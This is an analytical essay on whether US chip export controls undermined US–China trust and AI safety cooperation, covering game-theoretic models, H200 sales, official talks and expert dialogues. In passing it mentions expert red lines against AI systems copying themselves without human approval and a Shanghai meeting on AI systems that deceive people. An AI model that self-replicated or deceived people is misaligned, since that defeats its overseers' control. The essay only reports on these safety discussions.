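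Whether chip controls make Americans seem less sincere depends less on the controls themselves than on how Americans justify them. A Chinese listener can see controls defended as military policy as ordinary rivalry, and still believe what an American safety researcher says. But if Americans defend the controls as AI safety, that listener has reason to wonder whether other American appeals to AI safety also serve other purposes.

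Americans have their own doubts about China's sincerity, and these have little to do with chips. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence", in which Western readers see their own concerns in a Chinese document. The Chinese word in the pledge, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political stability. China does place heavy demands on its companies in the name of *anquan*. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, developers of generative AI must document where their training data came from, pass tests that cover 31 listed risks and file plans for handling forbidden output. These rules are good evidence that Beijing takes *anquan*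 seriously, but weaker evidence that it means what an American safety researcher would mean by safety, since some of the listed risks concern political content. An American sceptic would still have this doubt if Washington lifted every chip control.

### When a loss of trust matters

How much a loss of trust matters depends on what the two countries are trying to do together. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, compare US–China AI policy to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. Several hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together is better for everyone, so a hunter who expects the others to take part has no reason to go after rabbits, but one who expects them to leave should go after a rabbit first.

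Babic and Wong contrast the stag hunt with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. A driver who knows the other will swerve does best by driving on, whereas a hunter who knows the other will cooperate does best by cooperating too. For Babic and Wong, the reward for cooperating is partly commercial, but it also includes avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one country overestimates the threat from the other.

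They give no numbers for the game, but invented ones can show when trust makes a difference. Suppose joint cooperation is worth 4 to each country and going alone is worth 3. A country that cooperates while the other goes alone gets nothing.

| | The other country cooperates | The other country goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Go alone** | 3 | 3 |

If the other country will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, while going alone is always worth 3, so cooperating is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 75 per cent. If a new chip rule lowers China's estimate of the chance that the US will cooperate from 80 to 70 per cent, the value of cooperating falls from 3.2 to 2.8 and China should go alone. If the rule lowers the estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, the value falls from 1.6 to 1.2, but China was already going alone. The rule reduces trust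 by ten points in both cases but reduces cooperation only in the first.

The game also shows why lost cooperation can be hard to recover. If China withdraws, Americans who notice will lower their own estimate of the chance that China will cooperate, and withdraw too. Once both countries go alone, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. To resume cooperation, both would have to become confident in each other at about the same time.

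The 75 per cent threshold depends on the payoffs, especially the payoff to a country that cooperates alone. A country loses little by agreeing on a telephone number for AI emergencies, even if the other side never answers. If cooperating alone is worth 2 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, and cooperation is still worthwhile after trust drops from 80 to 70 per cent. Letting foreign experts test an unreleased model is much riskier, because they might learn things that help a rival. If cooperating alone is worth −4 in that case, the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent. Chip denial could therefore rule out ambitious projects without preventing modest ones, which is consistent with the long survival of Xiao Qian's dialogue with Brookings. Anyone who blames the controls for the absence of an ambitious project also has to show that the two countries once trusted each other enough to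 attempt it, and there is little evidence that they did.

Babic and Wong choose the stag hunt because one person's use of an AI model, such as a downloaded DeepSeek model, does not use it up. That reason seems insufficient. In a stag hunt, each side would rather cooperate with a cooperating partner than take advantage of it, and this may not hold for some of what countries want from AI. A military lead, for instance, is valuable only because the other side lacks it.

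The game in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a country that goes alone while the other cooperates gets 5 instead of 3. This could happen if both countries promised to stop training more capable models and one of them secretly carried on. Each country now does better by going alone whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other cooperates, and 3 rather than 0 if the other does not. Even if a country is certain that the other will keep its word, that gives it no reason to keep its own. Goodwill solves this problem only if it is so strong that a country no longer wants the advantage.

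Verification can solve this problem. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, and a country that is caught ends up with 3 instead of 5. Against a partner who is certain to cooperate, cheating is then worth 5 − 2*d* on average, which is less than the 4 from cooperating if inspectors catch more than half of it. If they catch all of it, cheating is worth 3 and the game is the original stag hunt again, with its threshold of 75 per cent. If they catch three-quarters of it, the threshold is about 86 per cent. Verification therefore allows trust to help where it was useless before. The two sides still need some trust, but they need less as inspection improves.

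The scholars can blame chip denial for only some of the obstacles to cooperation. Where neither country would gain by cheating, as when one explains an accident quickly and honestly to the other, a loss of trust may well be the main obstacle, and the controls may be part of the cause. For an agreement to hold back dangerous models, the main obstacle is that neither side can check what the other is doing. Better relations over chips would not remove that obstacle, although they might make both countries more willing to accept inspectors.

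### Should Americans call the controls "AI safety"?

Zilan Qian raised the problem of sincerity in her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by someone who works on export controls, summarizes her main claim as being that the controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who call them that harm the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. Qian had described American researchers who showed their work on export controls to Chinese nationals, or assumed that a Chinese colleague would support it. To explain why this goes badly, she used the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's position shapes what they think.

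Silicon Ranch agrees that the researchers behaved foolishly and tries to identify their mistake. They reason that everyone wants to avoid an existential catastrophe, that the spread of powerful AI makes one more likely, and that export controls limit the spread, so everyone ought to support export controls. This leaves out who gets to keep the powerful AI. People in Beijing and Washington can agree that it is safer in few hands than in many and still disagree completely about whose. Chinese listeners also can't easily tell what motivates a given supporter of the controls, because some worry only about existential risk, some see China as an enemy, and some want to protect American industry.

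The two writers are closer on this point than their titles suggest, because a policy can lower the risk of a catastrophe even if it is unwise to call it "safety" in front of the people it targets. They do disagree about whether the controls prevent other safety work. According to the reply's summary, Qian argues that an antagonised China will be less willing to adopt Western safety practices. Silicon Ranch answers that different organisations can handle the controls and the engagement. The US government and RAND, an American think tank, work on the controls, while METR, a Californian group that tests AI models, and Concordia AI lead the engagement. A Chinese company that refuses to deal with the Commerce Department might still talk to METR.

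This argument has some merit, since scientists who meet regularly can judge one another as individuals and need not hold METR responsible for American trade policy. But Concordia is a weak example of an organisation insulated from the controls, because its founder, Brian Tse, told The Cognitive Revolution that the controls are an obstacle.

The division of labour also fails when the work needs the American government. If an AI accident looks like an attack, Chinese officials will want to hear from their American counterparts, not from a research group. The same American officials may then have to both restrict China's access to chips and cooperate with it on safety. When BIS (2026) announced new limits on remote access to American chips that November, it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to the Fudan researchers' account of the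 May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also the American representative for the planned government talks on AI. His Chinese counterparts therefore face a department that both offers them guardrails and drafts restrictions on their companies. They may be able to accept that, since governments often negotiate with rivals they are also trying to weaken, but METR's good reputation won't help them do so.

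Silicon Ranch also compares the controls to nuclear policy, where it says the best approach is to stop other countries from getting the bomb while working with them on reactor safety and waste. It ranks controls without engagement second and engagement without controls last. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most countries without nuclear weapons joined a treaty in which they gave up the bomb in return for access to civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Washington imposed the chip controls on its own and offered China nothing comparable. China is also too far along in AI to be kept out altogether, so its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons when serious arms talks began. Ranking controls alone above engagement alone also requires some estimate of how much danger the controls prevent, which the essay does not provide.

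The reply's one large concession is that keeping China from building frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, since the models of the time seemed well short of dangerous. It would let Chinese companies rent American computing power under supervision. The premise about danger has since weakened. In May 2026 the Fudan researchers wrote that security evaluations of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, had sharpened regulators' fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. As models become more dangerous, the safety case for denying chips grows stronger, but the controls also do more harm if they keep Chinese and American officials from talking about those models.

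### Chips that Washington allowed and Beijing held back

If chip denial were the main cause of Chinese distrust, one might expect some of that distrust to fade once Washington allowed sales. The H20 and H200 sales are only a rough test of this idea because they came with conditions and other restrictions continued.

Allowing chip sales may not be enough to build trust. Chinese regulators suspected that the H20 contained tools for tracking or shutdown, and the American argument for the sale can't have reassured them, since it gave China a good reason not to buy. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, personally persuaded the president to drop the ban by arguing that America is better off if China depends on American chips than if it does without them. Babic and Wong also count the leverage that comes from such dependence as a benefit to the United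 States.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip, in return for giving the US government 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department set out the conditions in January. The chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia, had to pass through the United States for testing before they reached Chinese customers, and the government collected its share there as a tariff. The Fudan researchers wrote that this detour increased Chinese fears that someone might tamper with the chips or install a backdoor, a hidden means of access. They also objected on principle, because accepting the fee and the American tests could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the rules of the supply chain. They thought that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access to the market.

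The fear of tracking has some basis, because American lawmakers have openly proposed it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make companies verify that AI chips stay where they are authorised to be, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains. The purpose is to catch smugglers, and a chip that reports its location is not a backdoor in the usual sense, but a Chinese bank or ministry may not care much about the distinction. Such chips would also be useful for verifying an agreement on AI, which matters for the prisoner's dilemma, but unfortunately American enforcement has already given the technology a bad name in China.

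Chinese firms received almost no H200 chips at first. In May Trump said that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. The Fudan researchers replied that this risked mistaking the effect for the cause, since American conditions had helped make the chips unattractive. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by mid-July Washington had licensed more buyers but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips arrived in August under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance, by then thought to be as many as 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

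By autumn, Beijing was clearly the main obstacle to H200 sales. About 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Meanwhile, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export control bureau, had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter and that Kress did not explain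 the halt.

(The size of the Hong Kong stockpile deserves some caution. If the quarter's sales had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost about $4,000, far less than an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the anonymous estimate is too high.)

### Distrust or self-reliance?

The Chinese government is reluctant about the H200, but Chinese companies do not seem to distrust it very much. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight of the chips. One person told Reuters that this was about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers had turned to middlemen and indirect routes. The resentment Tse described in Chinese industry may be real, but it has not stopped companies from paying a large premium for American hardware.

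Industrial policy explains the state's behaviour better than fear of backdoors does. The Information, as cited by AsiaOne, reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. For running finished models, officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips. A backdoor would be about as dangerous in a training cluster as anywhere else. But Chinese chips run models well enough and cannot yet match the H200 in training, so Beijing lets the American chip in only where the domestic industry can't do the job. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. They would hardly have done so if they expected their government to treat every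 American chip as a security threat, though Beijing may still stop those cards at the border too.

Other evidence points to self-reliance. The Fudan researchers note that Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped within China in 2025. DeepSeek has also made its V4 model compatible with Huawei's processors. If the Chinese government wants those suppliers to grow, it has to guarantee them customers, whatever it thinks of Nvidia.

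*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, argues that this policy was not a reaction to American controls, because Xi Jinping's demand for technological self-reliance is old Communist Party doctrine that predates them. This account is compatible with Xiao's remark on the CISS website that the controls are speeding up Chinese innovation. China used to supply more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so for years the doctrine left plenty of room for American chips. That share has since fallen to around 5 per cent, according to figures that the Fudan researchers cite. Washington caused much of the fall by banning the products. Still, it's hard to believe that Beijing would ration a chip its companies badly want if the supply had never been cut off.

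The most plausible answer is therefore both, with the damage mainly to trust in the US as a reliable supplier. China was going to build its own chip industry anyway, but the controls, and even more the sudden changes in them, gave it good reason to hurry and to refuse to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Nobody can say how strict Beijing would have been without the October 2022 controls. But a few months of licences won't stop it from expecting interruptions, and the events of November 2026 will have reinforced that expectation. Washington filed its rule on remote computing on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), some of the changes in the rule surprised even the industry.

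If the damage to trust in US reliability lasts, the controls did more harm than their supporters usually admit. But lasting damage is also a weaker reason to lift the controls now, because trust would not return soon. Chinese scholars who say the controls did damage and Americans who doubt that a shipment of H200s would repair it may therefore both be right.

Some American officials evidently believe that restrictions still strain relations. In November Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Trump was right, Lutnick delayed enforcement out of concern for a trade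 truce rather than AI safety. But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, and the Commerce and Justice departments defended their handling of the case by describing an investigation that began in 2024.

### Chips as a test of sincerity

The Fudan researchers called chips the most readily verifiable test of sincerity in AI talks. This is reasonable, because it is easier to check whether a shipment arrived than whether officials meant what they said about shared risks at a summit. The researchers applied the test to "both sides", which people who quote them against Washington tend to overlook.

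Selling chips is some evidence of goodwill, or at least of a wish for good business, but it is hardly evidence of sincerity about safety. An American government could sell China every chip it wanted for the sake of the 25 per cent with no interest in preventing a catastrophe, or refuse to sell any while being terrified of one. A Chinese official who treats chip sales as a test of sincerity will misjudge American safety researchers who support the controls because they are frightened of the technology. A more informative test would look at what each government gives up for safety itself, such as by delaying its own companies' models until they pass tests for dangerous abilities.

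The result of the test has also become hard to judge. In May the Fudan researchers could plausibly blame both American conditions and Chinese caution for the lack of deliveries. By November Washington had issued the licences and the chips had reached Hong Kong. But Beijing was withholding approval for large imports and Washington was closing off rented computing power in other countries, so each government can point to something the other has blocked. Nvidia's halt in sales does not settle the matter, since the company has not said whether it stopped because of Washington, Beijing or reasons of its own. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

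## Did the controls close official and expert channels?

In 2023, a month after Washington tightened its chip rules, the US and China agreed to hold their first official talks on AI. Three years later, their presidents met on the day another chip rule took effect. These events give little support to the idea that the controls close official (Track 1) channels. They fit better with the narrower complaint that disputes over technology crowd out discussion of safety once officials meet.

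### Chip rules and official talks since 2022

| Date | US chip rules | Official talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls | None yet |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter thresholds, in force from 17 November | |
| 15 November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | | First meeting, in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear weapons |
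| 2 December 2024 | Controls on fast memory and more chipmaking equipment | |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | None in 2025 |
| July 2025 | Washington promises H20 licences | |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the stronger H200 | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to start a dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | | Talks in New York |
| 24–26 September 2026 | | Announcement of a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
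| 16 November 2026 | Limits on remote access to chips, in force from 19 November | |
| 19 November 2026 | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

No AI channel existed when the first controls were issued, so the rules of October 2023 are a better test. When Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November, two days before those rules were due to take effect, Chinese officials had had four weeks to study them. Beijing still agreed to talk about AI, though it could easily have refused.

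Looser rules did not reliably bring talks back either. Washington promised Nvidia licences for the H20 in July 2025, but the two governments held no AI talks for the rest of that year. The agreement of May 2026 fits the scholars' argument better, since it came four months after BIS began to consider H200 exports case by case. But officials also had a new reason to talk that spring. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) pointed out that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Officials worried about such attacks would have wanted to talk to Beijing regardless of chip sales.

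Beijing has closed official channels to protest US actions on Taiwan. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Both times it announced the decision and gave the reason. It has made no comparable announcement about suspending AI talks over chip controls.

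The table may still understate the harm. Officials decide when to publish chip rules, and they can hold one back if they expect it to wreck a summit. Talks would then survive every published rule, even if a harsher or worse-timed one would have ended them. Trump guessed that Howard Lutnick delayed action on the Megaspeed case to avoid a row with Beijing, which would be an example of such a delay if true. The table also leaves out any meetings that nobody proposed because relations were too poor.

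### The Geneva meeting

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after their presidents agreed to talks. According to Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. He thinks the two delegations expected different conversations and made no meaningful progress.

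The Chinese side did object to the restrictions there, as Geopolitechs recounts. But Xiao describes Beijing's general approach to AI talks in almost the opposite way from Singer, saying it has "consistently called for substantive technical engagement rather than politicized discussions". Sending a team of diplomats is hard to reconcile with that description, unless the American restrictions had already politicised the subject. Chinese officials may well have thought so, in which case they would have considered a complaint about chips part of the meeting's business, while the Americans considered it a distraction.

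China had scientists who could have discussed extreme risks at Geneva. Two months earlier, several of them had met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on things that AI systems should never do. But China had no obvious official body to send them, since CnAISDA did not launch until nine months after Geneva.

How much the controls contributed to the failure depends on what would have happened without them. The Chinese delegation would have had one fewer grievance and perhaps more patience for the American agenda. If it had still consisted of diplomats facing technical specialists, the conversation might have had nearly as little substance. The controls may also have determined who came, however, since a government that mainly wants trade restrictions lifted has little reason to send a machine-learning researcher. The meeting went ahead either way, but the controls changed what the Chinese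 side wanted from it. For a first meeting on an unfamiliar subject, that may have been almost as damaging as not meeting at all.

The one substantive result of that period was the affirmation on nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi made themselves in Lima on 16 November 2024. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, overstates this by calling it a signed agreement. The two leaders affirmed a principle and signed no treaty. Still, they did so after two years of chip controls, and Washington issued its next large package of controls 16 days later.

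### Why the talks lapsed

The two governments did not hold another AI meeting for 28 months after Geneva. Xiao finds this gap remarkable, given that they are the world's two leading AI powers and the technology was moving so fast.

Biden was still president for the first eight months of the gap, so Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 does not explain them. A new chip restriction does not explain them either, because no major rule came out between the Geneva meeting and December 2024. There are other plausible causes. The first meeting had disappointed the Americans, an election was less than six months away, and in July China broke off arms-control talks in a dispute over Taiwan. Chinese resentment of the existing controls may also have contributed, though it had not prevented the first meeting.

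For 2025, the change of administration is a much better explanation than the chip controls. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li, describes how quickly the US government lost interest in working with other countries to govern AI. Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. In February the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, and in June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Britain also refused to sign in Paris. Most of these decisions concerned American policy towards the whole world,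 so a Chinese reaction to chip controls would not have produced them.

Li compares AI with climate change, on which the two countries had cooperated through their leaders and senior envoys. That cooperation shrank sharply in Trump's first term, when he withdrew his support. Chips had nothing to do with that decline, so it seems that a new president's dislike of the subject is enough to end official talks.

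In 2025 Washington relaxed its chip policy while becoming less interested in safety talks. Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, argued that November, after the reversal on the H20, that the new administration saw AI as a race that somebody would win. In his view, it therefore cared less about governance than Biden's had, but was more willing to let Chinese companies build on American technology. The White House seems not to have wanted talks even as it relaxed chip denial, which suggests that chip denial was not what kept the two governments apart.

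Werbach expected some cooperation on the safety of frontier AI. He saw it as the only possible area of cooperation the two administrations shared, because neither country wants its systems to behave in ways their makers did not intend. He was less hopeful about cyberattacks and mass persuasion. Each government fears their use by others, but they have military or intelligence value, and he doubted that either country would give them up. That obstacle would remain even if Washington abolished all its chip export controls.

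### Talks in New York

The talks planned for September 2026 nearly met the kind of obstacle the scholars describe. That summer, American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent warned of sanctions. BIS was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had obtained advanced American chips illegally. In a Reuters story carried by CTV News, the consultant Paul Triolo said that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue and the presidents' meeting on 24 September, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how severely. Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to Chinese models.

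The talks went ahead on Sunday 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and that Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. The short Chinese account was mostly about trade and mentioned AI only in its last sentence. Afterwards Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no details, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). So the threat of sanctions did not stop the talks, but this does not show how severe sanctions would have affected them.

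Four days later China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first official AI dialogue of any kind had taken place in Geneva. A Chinese newspaper's report of the same briefing, 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), adds that He and Bessent led the AI discussion in New York themselves. Both men were also their countries' chief trade negotiators, whereas the Geneva meeting had been between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats.

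Attaching the AI dialogue to the trade talks makes it harder to abandon than one that depends on officials' interest in AI, because both governments badly want the trade talks to continue. But it also puts catastrophic risk on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the organisers had kept the New York agenda flexible across all these subjects. According to the Reuters story, export controls had increasingly dominated the trade talks. China brought the controls into a safety meeting in Geneva, but it no longer needs to do so because safety is now discussed in meetings where the controls already come up.

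### What the September summit produced

At the presidents' summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical.

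The U.S. and Chinese accounts of the dialogue differ in small ways. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text has it "in November". These differences are trivial, but a channel for emergencies needs precise terms, and the governments left more important ones open. Berkowitz notes that they did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

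Even so, the incident channel is close to the emergency contact points between agencies that Xiao had proposed three weeks earlier. It is also the kind of cooperation that requires the least trust. The two governments agreed on it while the export controls remained in place, only weeks after Bessent had threatened sanctions.

Neither government wanted to go much further, and chips were not the main reason. In September American AI companies were calling for coordination with China and slower development. The Trump administration flatly rejected slowing down, as Curi and Caputo report, and China's foreign ministry also pushed back, warning of "fear-mongering". At the summit Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026). On 28 September a Chinese spokesman said Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington, but that the UN should remain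 the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So the two governments also disagreed about where to make rules, and changing chip policy would not settle that disagreement.

### A new chip rule and a summit in Shenzhen

In a New York speech on 10 November, covered by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the most technical agenda an American official had described for these talks since Geneva.

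In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The US rule on remote access to chips was a direct test of that advice. Washington filed it three days before the summit, and according to Morrison Foerster, it took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

The summit went ahead, and Xi, who was hosting, did not let the new rule spoil it, whatever he thought of the rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that the two men spoke for an hour. Xi talked of managing differences.

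Their results on AI are less impressive. On 20 November Bessent said that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments keep to this agreement, it extends the 2024 affirmation from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. But Voice of America reported that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement. AsiaOne mentions no exchange on testing and no separate session of the dialogue, although both governments had promised a further exchange that month.

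The new rule may have prevented that exchange. Chinese officials could have been willing to hold a friendly summit but not to let specialists discuss frontier models that same week. No public evidence shows that this happened, and there are other possible causes. An hour is short for two presidents who also had trade, Iran and energy to discuss. Trump again rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that the two sides might prefer to start with something easy.

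The best evidence of whether chip rules damage safety talks would come from the specialists' meetings that follow a summit, because presidents have many reasons to keep the summit itself on course. A Chinese ministry that resents a rule can more easily punish Washington by sending junior people to a working group, or by sending people with instructions to talk about chips.

### Expert dialogues

Expert (Track 2) talks continued throughout the period when officials did not meet. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. China Focus counts five, the first at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the month BIS tightened the chip rules. The others were in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice later that year, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London.

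The Beijing meeting produced a statement with five red lines, including that AI systems should not help develop weapons of mass destruction or copy themselves without human approval. The Shanghai meeting, which Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio both attended, dealt with AI systems that deceive people. These are technical subjects, and none of the results Li describes concerns chips. The scientists seem to have discussed the most extreme risks without first settling the argument over export controls, which the officials in Geneva could not do.

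Other contacts continued. In April 2025, the month Washington blocked the H20, Singapore hosted a safety research conference that led to a shared list of priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. That spring, Concordia AI published work on AI safety with Carnegie and Oxford researchers, and in July it hosted the safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 10 March 2026, the Safe AI Forum, the American group that convenes the International Dialogues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI and discuss international coordination.

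Li concludes that this cooperation "intensified" while official cooperation collapsed. He has worked at Fudan's AI governance centre, so he knows these circles well and probably sympathises with them. His evidence clearly shows that the talks survived but is weaker on whether they grew. He counts 12 rounds of the Brookings-CISS dialogue, which had already reached 11 by January 2025, at a pace of about one every six months. If both counts are right, the two teams held only one more round in the following year or more. That would be a marked slowdown, although they updated their joint glossary in January 2026 and may have met in other ways.

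The expert talks lasted partly because they did not need either government's support. Private foundations paid for the Brookings dialogue, and universities and independent groups convened most of the others. A chip rule gives none of these organisations a reason to stop. But their independence also limits what the talks can achieve. Li says that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the American standards agency's work, and that the Americans who attend such dialogues are rarely among those who brief Congress about China. Chinese participants have more influence at home, but their official ties make Western colleagues wonder whether their analysis is independent.

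Chinese scientists signed the red lines in March 2024, but in May their government sent diplomats to Geneva to discuss other issues. Keeping expert channels open was not enough to bring the experts' conclusions into the official talks.

### What researchers risk by taking part

Xiao is more pessimistic about expert contact than Li. She writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly, and that those who do may fear political or regulatory trouble for themselves or their employers, or damage to their reputations. Some may also fear that a good-faith discussion about safety will make it harder for them to travel or work with foreign colleagues later. She recommends meeting online or in third countries.

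She and Li may both be right, because they are describing different people. A Turing Award winner or a former vice minister can attend a well-funded dialogue with little fear for their career. A young engineer at a Chinese AI company, or an American researcher who hopes for a government job, has more to lose and is less likely to be invited. Safety work depends on many such people because they run the tests.

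The locations of the International Dialogues fit Xiao's concern about travel. An American organisation convenes them, but three of the five were in Europe, two were in China and none were in the United States. There could be ordinary reasons for this, such as where the hosts and funders are based. The Wall Street Journal also reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. If the report is right, China itself caused some of the loss of contact.

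Xiao does not say that chip controls caused these fears, and for the most part they probably did not. Visa rules, suspicion of spying and government secrecy would deter researchers even without the controls. But the controls can make contact seem riskier when Washington investigates particular companies. Once BIS was looking into how Moonshot had obtained its chips, an American who met Moonshot's engineers to compare safety tests would have been meeting employees of a company suspected of buying smuggled chips. The meeting might be legal, but a cautious university lawyer or a company's head of security could advise against it, and nobody would record that as a closed channel.

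## What the controls do to shared evaluation work

The expert dialogues produced red lines, a glossary and lists of research priorities, but testing models together would require more from both countries. In a joint evaluation, an institute in each country would test the same models for the same dangerous abilities, carefully enough that each could rely on the other's results. The institutes would have to agree on the threat they were testing for and on a set of questions or tasks. They would also need access to the models, compute to run them, and rules about who may see the results.

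US chip controls directly restrict only the compute used in shared evaluations. Any damage to the rest of the work is indirect and comes from what officials, lawyers and companies become unwilling to share.

### What Shanghai AI Lab tested

The Chinese side already has methods and results it could bring to such a project. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a set of procedures for judging whether a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. They describe each threat by where people use the model and under what oversight, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. For example, a novice with a downloaded model is a different threat from a novice using the same model through a monitored chat service.

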